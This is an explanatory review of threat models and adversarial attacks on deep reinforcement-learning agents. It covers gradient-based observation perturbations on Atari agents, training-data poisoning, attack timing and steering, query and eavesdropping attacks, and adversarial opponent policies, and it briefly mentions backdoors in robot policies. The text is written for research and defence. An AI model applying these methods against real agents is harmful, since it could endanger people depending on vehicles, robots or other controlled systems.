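# Threat models for attacks on reinforcement-learning agents

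## What an attacker can touch in a reinforcement-learning system

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trying actions and collecting numerical rewards. Over many attempts, the agent learns which actions tend to earn higher rewards, without being told which ones were right. When a neural network chooses the actions, the method is called deep reinforcement learning. It produced AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and engineers have since tried it on driving, robot control, algorithmic trading and power grids.

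In early 2017, two research groups showed that slightly altered screen images could make reinforcement-learning agents trained on Atari games choose bad actions. *The Faults in Our π∗s* (2018), by one of those groups, Behzadan and Munir, describes more generally what an attacker could reach in such a system. The victim is the agent under attack, and the attacker is anyone who tries to make the victim fail or behave as the attacker chooses.

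### The learning loop

At each time step $t$, the environment is in a state $s_t$, which for a driving agent would include the position of every car and the colour of the traffic lights. The agent receives an observation $x_t$ through its sensors and picks an action $a_t$. The action moves the environment to a new state $s_{t+1}$, the agent collects a reward $r_t$, and the next step begins. One run from start to finish, such as a drive or a game, is called an episode.

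The usual mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function $R(s, a)$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The model assumes that the agent knows the state. Real agents mostly don't, so many papers use the partially observable version, which adds an observation function $O(x \mid s)$, the probability of each observation in each state. This addition matters for security because an attacker can alter $x$ without changing $s$.

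A policy $\pi(a \mid x)$ is the rule by which the agent chooses actions from what it observes. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, the return being the discounted sum of rewards over an episode:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t, \qquad \pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its undiscounted value.

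How the agent finds a good policy determines how somebody can corrupt it. Take Q-learning, one of the standard methods. It estimates $Q(s, a)$, the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing the best actions afterwards. After each step the algorithm moves its estimate towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

A deep Q-network, the neural-network version of Q-learning, stores its experience as records of state, action, reward and next state, and trains on random batches of them. An attacker who can edit these records can raise a reward, which raises the estimated value of that action, or replace the next state, which makes the agent credit the action with the value of a state it did not lead to. Because each estimate is used to update the estimates for earlier states, the error spreads to those states too.

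An attacker can change an agent's policy only while the agent is learning. Developers often freeze the policy after training, so that new observations affect the agent's next action but not the network's parameters. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction between execution and training in *Physical AI*, a survey of learned robot control. An attacker can affect a frozen agent only through what reaches it during the episode. Once the attacker leaves, the policy is unchanged, although physical harm such as a car crash remains. If the agent is learning, the damage stays in its parameters. Some deployed agents keep learning, so an altered observation can both cause a harmful action and corrupt the policy. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026) therefore recommends that evaluators keep testing after the attack ends and report how long the system takes to recover.

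### The parts of a threat model

A threat model specifies when the attacker acts, through which channel, within what budget, with what knowledge and for what purpose. According to *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of agents that plan with a learned model of their environment, a claim to have attacked such a system is meaningful only if the threat model is explicit. The survey also covers whether the attacker adapts over time and whether the effect survives retraining or a rollback to an earlier version.

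An attack can happen during training or deployment. Behzadan and Munir name five channels for it: the environment, the sensors, the reward signal, the stored experience and the actuators. Their examples come from driverless cars. An attacker could rearrange obstacles on the road, dazzle the cameras with a laser, or spoof GPS signals so that a reward based on distance to the destination is wrong. An attacker with access to the stored experience could rewrite it. If a tampered actuator carries out a different action from the one the agent chose, the agent records the outcome under the wrong action.

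Schott, Delas and colleagues point out in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) that an altered observation affects the rest of the episode only if it changes the agent's decision. But an altered transition immediately puts the environment into a different state, and all later steps follow from that state.

The budget for an observation attack is usually a bound on distance, $\|x' - x\|_p \le \epsilon$, where $x'$ is the altered observation. With $p = \infty$, no pixel or sensor reading may change by more than $\epsilon$. Behzadan and Munir also consider capping the number of pixels altered per step and how often the attacker may alter a frame. The budget can also be a share of the records for an attacker who corrupts training data, or a number of queries for one who probes the victim from outside. Some limit is necessary because an attacker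 who may replace the whole image can show the victim anything, and we then learn very little about the victim from a successful attack.

A white-box attacker has full access to the victim's internals, especially the network's weights, and can compute small harmful changes from the network's gradient. A grey-box attacker has partial access, and a black-box attacker sees only the victim's behaviour. Papers apply these labels differently, so a paper's account of what the attacker had is a safer guide than its label. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Pintor and colleagues, 2022) lists six things an attacker may or may not know: the training data, the observations, the learning algorithm, the policy, the actions and the reward. In one common attack, the attacker trains a substitute for the victim, works out an attack on the substitute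 and then uses it on the victim. The survey classes this as grey-box, while Behzadan and Munir class it as black-box. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that training a substitute from scratch requires access to the victim's training environment, and that imitating the victim requires either pairs of its observations and actions or permission to query it.

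Demontis and colleagues concede that white-box attacks are often unrealistic but defend them as a worst-case test. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same reasoning to teams of agents that must respect safety limits. Its attacker knows the global state and the victims' algorithms, but may alter the observations of only a limited number of agents, each within a distance bound. An attack that succeeds with full access reveals a real weakness, even if few attackers could exploit it, but a failed attack does not rule out a better one that would succeed.

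An attacker may want to minimise the victim's return, steer the environment into a chosen state, or teach the victim a policy of the attacker's choosing. Attackers who only want to copy the policy form a separate branch, concerned with privacy. A backdoor is behaviour planted in a policy that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In the taxonomy of NIST (2025), the US standards institute, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data.

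The evidence that an attack succeeded has to match the attacker's goal. *Towards Safe World Models* traces an attack from a changed internal prediction to a changed plan, a changed action and then actual harm, and recommends reporting success at the furthest step the experiment demonstrated. Showing that a driving model predicts the wrong pixels, for example, does not demonstrate harm, because the model may still drive well.

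Three kinds of attacker recur throughout the research. An observation attacker changes the observations a trained victim receives, but not the environment itself. A poisoner corrupts what the victim learns from, and so changes the resulting policy. An opponent is another agent in the same environment that harms the victim through its own behavior, without altering the victim's sensors or training data. Theorists model this setting as a two-player Markov game.

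### A crossing with three attackers

In an invented example, a driving agent comes to a crossing that is clear 95% of the time. Going earns a reward of 1 if the crossing is clear and −10 if a car is present. Waiting earns 0. Each episode is one crossing, so the return is a single reward. A policy of looking first and going only when the crossing is clear has an average return of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95.

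The observation attacker hides every car. The victim then always sees an empty crossing and always goes, which averages 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45, although the attacker altered only 5% of the observations. If a faulty sensor instead flips 5% of readings at random, the victim still averages about 0.88, because most of the flips only make it wait at an empty crossing. A phantom car and a hidden car each change one action, but the phantom car lowers the reward by 1 (from 1 to 0), while the hidden car lowers it by 10 (from 0 to −10).

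Counting changed actions would score the phantom and the hidden car equally. Random faults would also be a poor test of how an agent handles an attacker who chooses when to act. *Towards Safe World Models* states the general rule that evidence of robustness to random corruption is not evidence of robustness to an adaptive adversary.

The poisoner acts earlier, during training. It rewards Go when a car is present, for example by changing −10 to +1 in the stored records (how little an attacker needs to change is a separate research problem). The victim learns to always choose Go, and its average reward at deployment is 0.45 without any further tampering.

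The two attacks cause equal losses but have to be measured differently. To measure the observation attack, a tester runs one trained victim with the attacker switched on and then off. Poisoning can't be switched off at deployment, so the tester has to compare the policies from two training runs, one clean and one corrupted, in a clean environment. A short trial can easily miss the damage, because there is a 36% chance that no car appears in 20 crossings, and the poisoned victim then behaves exactly like an unpoisoned one. More generally, Gao and colleagues report that 20 trials without a failure are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 13.9%.

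The opponent always sends a car, so a victim that looks first waits every time and earns 0. Its return has fallen further than under either of the other attacks, but the victim has made no mistake, because no policy could do better with a car always in the way. Suppose instead that the opponent drives in an odd way the victim never met in training, and that this causes the victim to go rather than wait. It earns −10 where waiting would have earned 0, and only that 10-point difference is due to a flaw in the victim.

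A fall in return therefore needs a baseline, the best return that any policy could earn under the same attack.

| Situation | Victim's average return | Best achievable return | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Every car hidden | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Poisoned in training, no attacker at deployment | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Opponent always sends a car, victim waits | 0 | 0 | 0 |
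| Opponent always sends a car, victim goes | −10 | 0 | 10 |

In the row for hidden cars, every observation reads "clear", so no policy that relies on those observations can tell one crossing from another, and going every time beats waiting every time. The victim would need a second sensor, not better training, to improve on this. If a car were present more than one time in eleven, however, waiting would be the better response to this attacker, and the victim's readiness to go would count as a flaw.

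There is a further complication in the words "the same attack". Imagine an attacker who reverses every observation. The victim that looks first now earns −0.5. A policy trained against this attacker would learn to read the signal backwards and earn the full 0.95, but only until the attacker stops reversing, at which point it too earns −0.5. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs or retrains against the defended victim, and it needs a stricter baseline:

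$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\xi \in \Xi} \mathbb{E}[G \mid \pi, \xi]$$

Here $\xi$ is an attacker and $\Xi$ the set of attackers that the threat model allows. Schott and colleagues use an objective of this form to find the policy that performs best against the worst attacker allowed. At the crossing, if the attacker may alter any observation, the optimal value is 0.45, and the policy that achieves it ignores its sensors and always goes. Schott and colleagues warn of a similar effect in general, where allowing too wide a set of attacks makes training drift towards a trivial policy that treats every state alike. They also regard the full worst-case problem as intractable for most realistic tasks, which is why researchers usually approximate it by training an attacker and a victim against each other. The attacker this training produces may be much weaker than the worst one allowed.

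### How surveys classify the attacks

Surveys classify these attacks differently. Demontis and colleagues classify them by whether the attacker can alter only test data or training data as well, and by the kind of security violation that results. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, classify them by what is perturbed: state, action, reward or model. Schott and colleagues separate altered observations from altered dynamics and leave out altered rewards, on the grounds that the reward function matters only during training. Their scheme excludes the poisoner at the crossing but includes the opponent as a change in dynamics, since one of their examples is a change in the speed of surrounding vehicles. Behzadan and Munir (2018) treated the security of these agents separately from the study of agents that compete with one another, but acknowledged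 that the two overlap.

These schemes are all valid, but attacks in the same category can need different defences. For example, the observation attacker and the opponent both attack at test time. A filter that cleans up sensor readings may stop the observation attacker, but it won't help against an opponent whose car is really there.

The same caution applies to success rates, which attack papers often report. Gao and colleagues warn that these rates cannot be compared directly across threat models or objectives. Their survey covers attacks on robot policies that turn images and instructions into movements. One backdoor made robots carry out long action sequences chosen by the attacker, with an average success rate of 58.4%. A small visual patch cut task success by up to 100%. These figures don't show that the patch is the stronger attack, because the patch's figure is a maximum while the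 backdoor's is an average, and making a robot fail is much easier than making it do something in particular.

Even within one threat model, an attack's success rate depends on how the tester counts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper on attempts to make AI models misbehave, recommends that testers specify what counts as success, which goals the attacker pursues, under what conditions, and how they combine single attempts into an overall rate. At the invented crossing, the attacker who hides cars causes a collision in 100% of encounters with a car but in 5% of all crossings.

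## Changing what a trained agent sees (2017 to 2019)

The first attacks on deep reinforcement learning used mathematics from image classification. Computer-vision researchers already knew that a small, carefully chosen change that people don't notice can make a neural network mislabel a picture. They call the altered picture an adversarial example. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) gave a fast method for making one, and between January and May 2017 four groups published attacks of this kind on agents that play Atari games. The networks they attacked were small, some with only two convolutional layers and one hidden layer of 256 units, so the numbers below describe the agents of that period.

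### The fast gradient sign method

Suppose first that the victim computes a linear function $g(x) = w^\top x$ of its input, and that the attacker may add a perturbation $\eta$ with no entry larger than $\epsilon$ in size. The output then changes by

$$w^\top \eta = \sum_i w_i \eta_i$$

The attacker can maximize each term separately by giving $\eta_i$ the full size $\epsilon$ and the same sign as $w_i$. The best perturbation is therefore $\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, which raises the output by $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$.

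That sum has one term for each number in the input. Many Atari agents took in the last four frames at 84 × 84 pixels each, a total of 28,224 numbers. If every weight had size 0.01, changing each pixel by 0.001 in the right direction would move the output by 0.28. If the signs of the changes were random, most of the terms would cancel, and the output would typically move about 168 times less (168 is the square root of 28,224).

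A deep network is not linear, but the method treats it as linear close to the given input. Let $J(\theta, x, y)$ be the loss, which measures how badly the output of a network with parameters $\theta$ fits the correct label $y$. For a small perturbation,

$$J(\theta, x + \eta, y) \approx J(\theta, x, y) + \eta^\top \nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)$$

The gradient now takes the place of $w$, and the same reasoning gives

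$$\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The method is fast because it needs only one backward pass through the network to compute the gradient. In one 2014 test, an image classifier mislabelled 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

The 2014 paper took this as evidence that neural networks are too linear to resist such changes. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that explanation directly and found evidence against it. An image and its altered version do not lie in the same linear region of the network, and the network is less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The method still fools networks, but it takes a single straight step through a curved function and can miss stronger attacks, so a policy that withstands it may still be vulnerable to them.

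### From correct labels to preferred actions

An image has a correct label. An Atari frame has no correct action written on it, so an attacker first has to decide what $y$ should be. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, assumed that the victim plays well and used its own preferred action, $a^* = \arg\max_a \pi(a \mid x)$, as the correct label. The loss becomes

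$$J = -\log \pi(a^* \mid x)$$

and raising it makes the victim less likely to do what it would otherwise have done. A deep Q-network (DQN) needs one more step. It always takes the action with the highest Q-value, so a tiny change to the frame usually leaves its choice exactly as it was, and the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Huang and colleagues therefore turned the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax,

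$$\pi(a \mid x) = \frac{e^{Q(x,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(x,a')}}$$

but only to compute the attack. During play the DQN still picked the action with the highest value.

Pushing a victim off its preferred action may not reduce its reward the most. *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2022) partly justifies treating these goals as equivalent. If the policy is optimal, maximising the cross-entropy between the perturbed and original policies produces the same perturbations as minimising the expected action value. This is not guaranteed for a mediocre policy, which an attack may even push towards a better action.

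Huang and colleagues compared three limits on the perturbation, scaled so that each depends on the same $\epsilon$. For an input of $d$ numbers, the limits are as follows.

| Limit | What the attacker does | With $\epsilon$ = 0.001 and $d$ = 28,224 |
|---|---|---|
| $\lVert\eta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$ | Changes every number by the same small amount | 0.001 each |
| $\lVert\eta\rVert_2 \le \epsilon\sqrt{d}$ | Changes numbers in proportion to the gradient | Euclidean length of 0.168 |
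| $\lVert\eta\rVert_1 \le \epsilon d$ | Changes the most influential numbers as far as possible | Total of 28.2, enough to turn 28 numbers from black to white |

For the same $\epsilon$, the $\ell_1$ attacker has the most freedom of the three, because any perturbation that meets the first limit also meets the second, and any that meets the second also meets the third.

Huang and colleagues attacked agents that played Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained the agents with DQN, with A3C, which runs many copies of an agent in parallel, and with TRPO, which limits how much the policy can change in one update. For each game and algorithm, they trained five policies from different random starting weights and attacked up to three of the best. In some combinations, such as Seaquest with A3C, only one policy was good enough. Each reported return is an average over ten episodes.

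Every combination of game and algorithm was vulnerable. In many cases a limit of 0.001 per pixel cut the return by half or more. An ordinary 8-bit image has 256 brightness levels, about 0.004 apart on the same scale, so saving the frame as a normal image file erases a change this small. The result shows how sensitive the networks were, but an attacker could exploit it only by editing pixel values inside the victim's software after the image had arrived. The $\ell_1$ attacker caused the largest losses, as expected given its extra freedom. In one Pong frame it drew a fake ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball.

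DQN was the most vulnerable of the three algorithms, especially to the $\ell_\infty$ attack on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. This ranking is tentative because there were so few policies per combination.

In *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, Kos and Song (2017) tested whether adversarial perturbations do more damage than random noise, using an A3C agent playing Pong. Uniform noise of up to 0.02 per pixel barely affected the agent, but noise of up to 0.05 severely reduced its score. The fast gradient sign method succeeded at much lower levels; they tested 0.001 and 0.005.

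### Attacking through a copy, and attacking during training

The attacks described so far assume that the attacker has the victim's weights. Huang and colleagues also tested two attackers without them. The first knew the training algorithm, the architecture and the environment, so it trained its own policy and computed perturbations on that. The second didn't know the algorithm either. The attack weakened with each loss of knowledge, but in most games even the second attacker lowered the return significantly. The $\ell_1$ attack hardly weakened, perhaps because any policy that has learned Pong responds to a fake ball as it would to a real one.

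Behzadan and Munir (2017) had reported this property, called transfer, a month earlier in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*. They took snapshots of a DQN as it learned Pong, drew 100 observations from its memory each time, and altered each one to make the network choose a different action. More than 70% of the perturbations also affected a second network trained on the same experience. A perturbation counted as successful if it changed the network's output on a single frame, which is weaker evidence of an effective attack than a lost game.

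Their main experiment used transfer to steer the learning itself. The attacker could change pixels but not the score. It first trained a policy on the reverse of the game score, so that it had a player that tried to lose. It then built a replica of the victim, training it on what the victim observed. At every step the attacker

1. looked up the action that the losing policy would take in the next state,
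2. used the replica to find a small change to the next frame that made this action look best,
3. showed the victim the changed frame.

The victim used the altered frame to compute its training target as well as to choose its next action. Its reward soon fell below that of an unattacked agent, and the victim kept losing for the rest of the run. *Models and Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Complex Adaptive Systems* (2017) reports that the two agents' rewards diverged at 12 epochs.

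Behzadan and Munir measured this reward while the attacker was still altering frames, so the result doesn't show how much of the damage would have remained on clean frames. The victim was also a weak player, with a winning average of 51% against a simple scripted opponent after about 16 hours of ordinary training.

### Choosing the moment

Altering every frame is wasteful in Pong because most moments don't affect the outcome. When Kos and Song altered only every tenth frame, the attack had little effect on the agent's play. When they computed a new perturbation every tenth frame and also applied it to the frames in between, the attack worked as well as computing a new one for every frame. Reusing perturbations saves computation, but the attacker still alters every frame.

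To reduce that number as well, they attacked only when the agent's value function, which estimates future reward, was above a threshold. This altered about 120 frames per episode and did far more damage than altering 125 evenly spaced frames.

Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, turned the number of attacked steps into an explicit budget. In an episode of $L$ steps, let $b_t$ be 1 if the attacker adds perturbation $\delta_t$ at step $t$ and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker's problem is

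$$\min_{b,\,\delta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{L} r_t\Big] \quad \text{with observations } x_t + b_t\delta_t \ \text{ and } \ \sum_t b_t \le \Gamma$$

where $\Gamma$ is much smaller than $L$. There are $2^L$ ways to choose the steps, and each alteration changes what the agent will observe later, so Lin and colleagues replaced the exact problem with a rule of thumb. For a policy that gives action probabilities, they computed

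$$c(x_t) = \max_a \pi(a \mid x_t) - \min_a \pi(a \mid x_t)$$

and attacked whenever $c$ reached a threshold $\beta$. If an agent gives "up" a probability of 0.90 and "down" 0.04, then $c$ = 0.86 and the moment probably matters. With probabilities of 0.35 and 0.32, $c$ is 0.03, and a wrong move costs little. For DQN they used the same softmax over Q-values as above.

This rule differs from the one based on the value function. Once the ball has passed the opponent's paddle, the value is high because the agent is about to score, but nothing it does can change the outcome. A strong preference for one action over another is a better sign that a mistake would greatly reduce the agent's reward, provided the agent has learned to tell good actions from bad.

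At the chosen steps, Lin and colleagues used a slower optimisation method to push the victim towards its least preferred action, with a distance threshold of 0.007. Across five Atari games, attacking 25% of the steps on average lowered the reward as much as attacking all of them. DQN was again more vulnerable than A3C, except on Pong, one of the games where Huang and colleagues had found DQN especially weak. Lin and colleagues suggest that stronger players may be more robust, since A3C usually scores higher on Atari.

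### Choosing the destination

A second tactic in the same paper, the enchanting attack, aimed to steer the victim to a state the attacker had chosen. The attacker trained a model to predict future frames from a sequence of actions. The attacker then sampled 2,000 action sequences, kept the 400 whose predicted endings came closest to the target state, and sampled again around those. Next, the attacker altered the current frame so that the victim would take the first action of the best sequence. After the victim moved, the attacker planned again from the new state, so one failed perturbation didn't ruin the attempt.

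Lin and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if the final frame was within a set distance of the target frame, because lost reward doesn't show whether this attack worked. For targets up to 40 steps away, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It did worse on Seaquest and Chopper Command, where randomly appearing enemies made the predictions less accurate.

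The targets were states where the agent ended up after taking random actions. This avoided bias in choosing targets and guaranteed that each could be reached, but an attacker who wants a particular crash may find that state harder to reach. The success rate also needs to be compared with how often the agent would have reached the same state without an attack.

Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018), in *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*, replaced the target state with a new reward. They held the victim's parameters fixed and trained a second network to produce perturbations, so that the two networks together pursued the attacker's reward. Under attack, their Pong victims aimed for the middle fifth of the opponent's score line. Because a ball that crosses that line also earns the victim a point, the victim's return could stay high while the attacker achieved its goal, and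 a test that measured only return would miss the attack.

### Attackers who can only listen

In *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2019) thought it unrealistic to assume that an attacker could train a copy of the victim in a proprietary system's environment, so they asked what an eavesdropper could do. Their attacker can intercept and alter the frames, as before, but can't play the game. Depending on the version of the threat model, it may also observe the victim's actions, rewards, both or neither.

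An attacker who saw only the victim's frames trained a network to predict the next frame. An attacker who also saw rewards could train the network to predict how much reward would follow a given frame, and one who saw actions could train it to imitate the victim. The attacker then computed perturbations on this network and applied them to the victim's frames.

The imitator worked about as well as a full copy trained in the victim's environment. The reward predictor generally needed larger perturbations. The frame predictor was usually weaker than the imitator, but in Breakout it roughly matched the others because the game has no randomness, so the next frame reveals the agent's action. An attacker can thus harm an agent's performance without knowing the agent's goal.

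Inkawhich and colleagues also found that small random noise alone badly hurt the performance of ordinary Atari agents, so they trained all their victims on noisy frames before attacking them. Otherwise, a copied attack might have seemed to work partly because any disturbance would have hurt the agent.

Other attackers can query the victim. In *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Peng and colleagues (2019) estimated the gradient by nudging each pixel up and down and measuring the change in output. This takes 14,112 queries for one 84 × 84 image, too many for an attack in real time. They cut the number to between about 1,200 and 6,000, with similar damage, by concentrating on areas where the gradient was already large. In a driving simulator, both this method and attacks based on imitating the victim did better than perturbations transferred from a separately trained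 agent.

### Changing actions or physics instead

An attacker can alter an agent's actions after the agent chooses them, instead of altering its observations. *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that perturbs the commands of simulated robots moving toward a goal. The attacker is itself a reinforcement-learning agent, rewarded for bringing the robot closer to a different goal. It needs a working copy of the victim to train on, but not the victim's weights.

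Lee and colleagues expected this to be harder than falsifying observations. A victim with false observations goes wherever the attacker steers it, while one with accurate sensors detects that it is off course and corrects itself at the next step.

Lee and colleagues counted how often the robot reached the attacker's goal and its proper goal in 1,000 steps. In the simpler of two tasks, an attacker that observed only the victim's actions and the distance to the attacker's goal brought the robot to that goal 11.1 times per episode, and the robot reached its proper goal 0.8 times. An attacker that also received the victim's sensor readings brought it to the attacker's goal 6.2 times. They think the extra readings acted as noise during the attacker's training. In the harder task, with a wheeled car, the better attacker brought the car to the attacker's goal 5.5 times, and the car still reached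 its proper goal 4.7 times. Results varied widely between training runs.

Further training under attack roughly halved the attacker's success, and it also lowered the victim's performance when nobody was attacking. But Lee and colleagues expected an attacker to do badly against a victim that had changed substantially since the attacker was trained, so a fair test of the defence would let the attacker retrain too.

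Xiao and colleagues searched for changes to the simulated physics that would make an unchanged policy end in a chosen state, such as a fall. They varied the masses and inertia of the body parts in two walking robots, and the friction and bumps of the road in the driving simulator, always by at most 10%. They compared a search guided by reinforcement learning with random search, measuring how far from the target state the agent finished. With the guided search, the one-legged Hopper finished almost exactly on target, at a distance of 0.0017, compared with 1.89 for random search. The other walker finished at 5.76 with the guided search and 7.91 with the random one. The car finished only 9% closer with the guided search, at 22.75 compared with 25.02.

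### Who can reach the sensors

A practical objection to most of this work is that someone who can rewrite the input to another agent's neural network, frame by frame, has already broken into the system. Xiao and colleagues list ten attacks on observations and mark none of them as physically feasible. They consider altered dynamics the more realistic danger, since an attacker can put slippery material on a road without access to the car's electronics. The objection also applies to the eavesdropper, who must still be able to alter the frames.

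That access is plausible in some systems. Inkawhich and colleagues describe a vehicle that sends its camera feed over a wireless network to a server, where the policy runs. An attacker on that network might alter the images without touching the vehicle. Xiao and colleagues add malicious code to the software that processes a camera's pictures. Speed is another obstacle. Behzadan and Munir point out that the attacker must predict the next frame, act faster than the victim samples its sensors, or delay the frame in transit.

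An attacker who changes the physical scene doesn't need to break into the agent's system. Huang and colleagues suggest that paint on a road could confuse a car's lane-following policy. The paint doesn't change the road's shape or grip, so this counts as an attack on observations, but the attacker has to choose the mark in advance. Xiao and colleagues came closest to testing this restriction. They computed one perturbation from the early frames of an episode and added it to all the later ones, and in Pong the first ten frames were enough for a strong attack. However, their perturbation stayed fixed to the pixels of the image, while a mark on a real road grows and shifts in view as the car approaches, under changing light. The Atari experiments don't show that an attack would still work under those conditions. An attacker who controls another car or player doesn't need paint or access to the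 victim's system, because the victim's sensors will accurately report whatever that car or player does.

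## Playing against a trained agent as an opponent (from 2019)

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) sets out a threat model in which the attacker can influence the victim only through the actions of another agent in the same environment. A pedestrian, for example, can change what a driverless car's camera records by stepping into the road, but can't edit the image's pixels. The attacker trains the other agent to make a particular victim fail, and the policy that agent learns is called an adversarial policy.

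### From a two-player game to a one-player problem

A two-player Markov game extends the Markov decision process by giving each player its own set of actions, $A_\alpha$ for the attacker and $A_\nu$ for the victim, and its own reward function, $R_\alpha$ or $R_\nu$. The transition function $T(s' \mid s, a_\alpha, a_\nu)$ depends on both players' actions. In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains, the other loses.

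When both players learn at once, each one's best policy depends on the other's, which keeps changing. Gleave and colleagues avoided this difficulty by holding the victim's policy $\pi_\nu$ fixed. The attacker then faces an ordinary Markov decision process with the transition function

$$T_\alpha(s' \mid s, a_\alpha) = \sum_{a_\nu} \pi_\nu(a_\nu \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a_\alpha, a_\nu)$$

Suppose that whenever the attacker lies down, the victim steps left and falls with probability 0.7, or steps right and gets past with probability 0.3. For the attacker, lying down is then an action that wins 70% of the time. The attacker can learn this by playing, the same way it would learn about gravity or friction.

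The attacker can't write down $T_\alpha$, even if it knows the physics of the game, because it doesn't know $\pi_\nu$. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't need $T_\alpha$, only many games against the victim. This makes the attack black-box, but it still requires a copy of the victim or permission to play it for millions of steps. The victim must also stay the same while the attacker trains, which Gleave and colleagues consider realistic for safety-critical systems.

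Some of the victims had recurrent networks, which carry memory from one step to the next. For these victims, the reduction is exact only if the state includes the victim's memory, which the attacker can't observe.

### Winning without standing up

The experiments used simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Other researchers had trained and released the victims in 2018. The victims learned by self-play against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents, for between 680 and 1,360 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues trained each attacker for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the number used for any victim. The attacker received a reward only at the end of a game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. Training each attacker took about eight hours on four processor cores.

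In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. The attacker played the blocker and the victim played the runner. A normal blocker from self-play won 47% of games, while the attacker won 86% without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. In Kick and Defend, a penalty shootout, the attacker played goalkeeper and also never stood up, yet it beat the typical victim more often than normal goalkeepers did.

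### Blind victims and motionless opponents

Gleave and colleagues tested two possible explanations for the attacker's high win rate. The attacker might have found an odd but effective way to block, or the victim might fail against any behaviour it hadn't met in training.

To test the first possibility, that the attacker was physically blocking the victim, they made a "masked" victim. It used the same policy but always saw the opponent in a typical starting position instead of its real one. If the attacker were physically in the way, hiding its position wouldn't help the victim. The results for You Shall Not Pass were as follows.

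| Victim | Games won by a normal blocker | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Sees its opponent | 47% | 86% |
| Blind to its opponent | 78% | 1% |

Blinding the runner to its opponent made it worse against a normal blocker but raised its win rate against the attacker from 14% to 99%. The attacker therefore won through what the runner saw. The blinded runner also provides a baseline for measuring the fall in return. Because it won 99% of games against this attacker, at least 85 percentage points of the sighted runner's losses were avoidable. The pattern was similar in the other games, though less clear.

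These victims did worse with more information, which never happens to an ideal Bayesian decision-maker. This suggests a trade-off in which each extra observation that helps in ordinary play also gives an opponent something to manipulate.

To test the second explanation, that the victims lost only because the attacker was unfamiliar, they replaced it with an opponent that moved at random and one that didn't move at all. Both were unlike anything in the victims' training, but each won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and Sumo, so unfamiliarity alone wasn't enough to beat those victims. In Kick and Defend, however, the same two opponents won as many as 30% to 50% of games, so many of the attacker's wins there were games that a motionless goalkeeper would also have won.

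Gleave and colleagues also recorded the activations in the victims' networks. They fitted a statistical model to the activations that a normal opponent produced, then measured how probable other opponents' activations were under that model. The attacker produced the least probable activations. The random opponent's were only slightly more probable, yet it hardly ever won outside Kick and Defend, so unusual activations alone can't explain the victims' defeats.

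### Weaker results in Sumo

In Sumo Humans, two humanoids wrestle in a ring and whoever falls first loses, so the attacker cannot win by lying down. It learned instead to kneel in a stable position at the centre. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two victims, the attacker won 62% and 45% of games, which were lower rates than normal opponents achieved.

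A rule change may account for part of the 88%. In the original version of the game, a player who fell before any contact got a draw. Gleave and colleagues counted such a fall as a loss so that an attack without contact could win, but the victims had trained under the original rule.

The attack did much worse in Sumo Ants, the same game with four-legged bodies. Gleave and colleagues had predicted this because they expected a victim to be more vulnerable when the attacker controls more of the numbers the victim observes. The opponent's joint positions take up 24 of those numbers for a humanoid but 15 for an ant. However, a four-legged body is presumably also harder to topple, and comparing two bodies can't separate these causes.

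### Retraining the victim, then the attacker

The obvious defence is to train the victim further against the attacker. In the game You Shall Not Pass, this cut the attacker's win rate to around 10%, but the victim, a runner, lost its ability to play well against a normal blocker. When Gleave and colleagues included normal blockers in the further training, the runner lost less of this ability. The normal blocker still won 57% of games, about ten points more than against the original victim.

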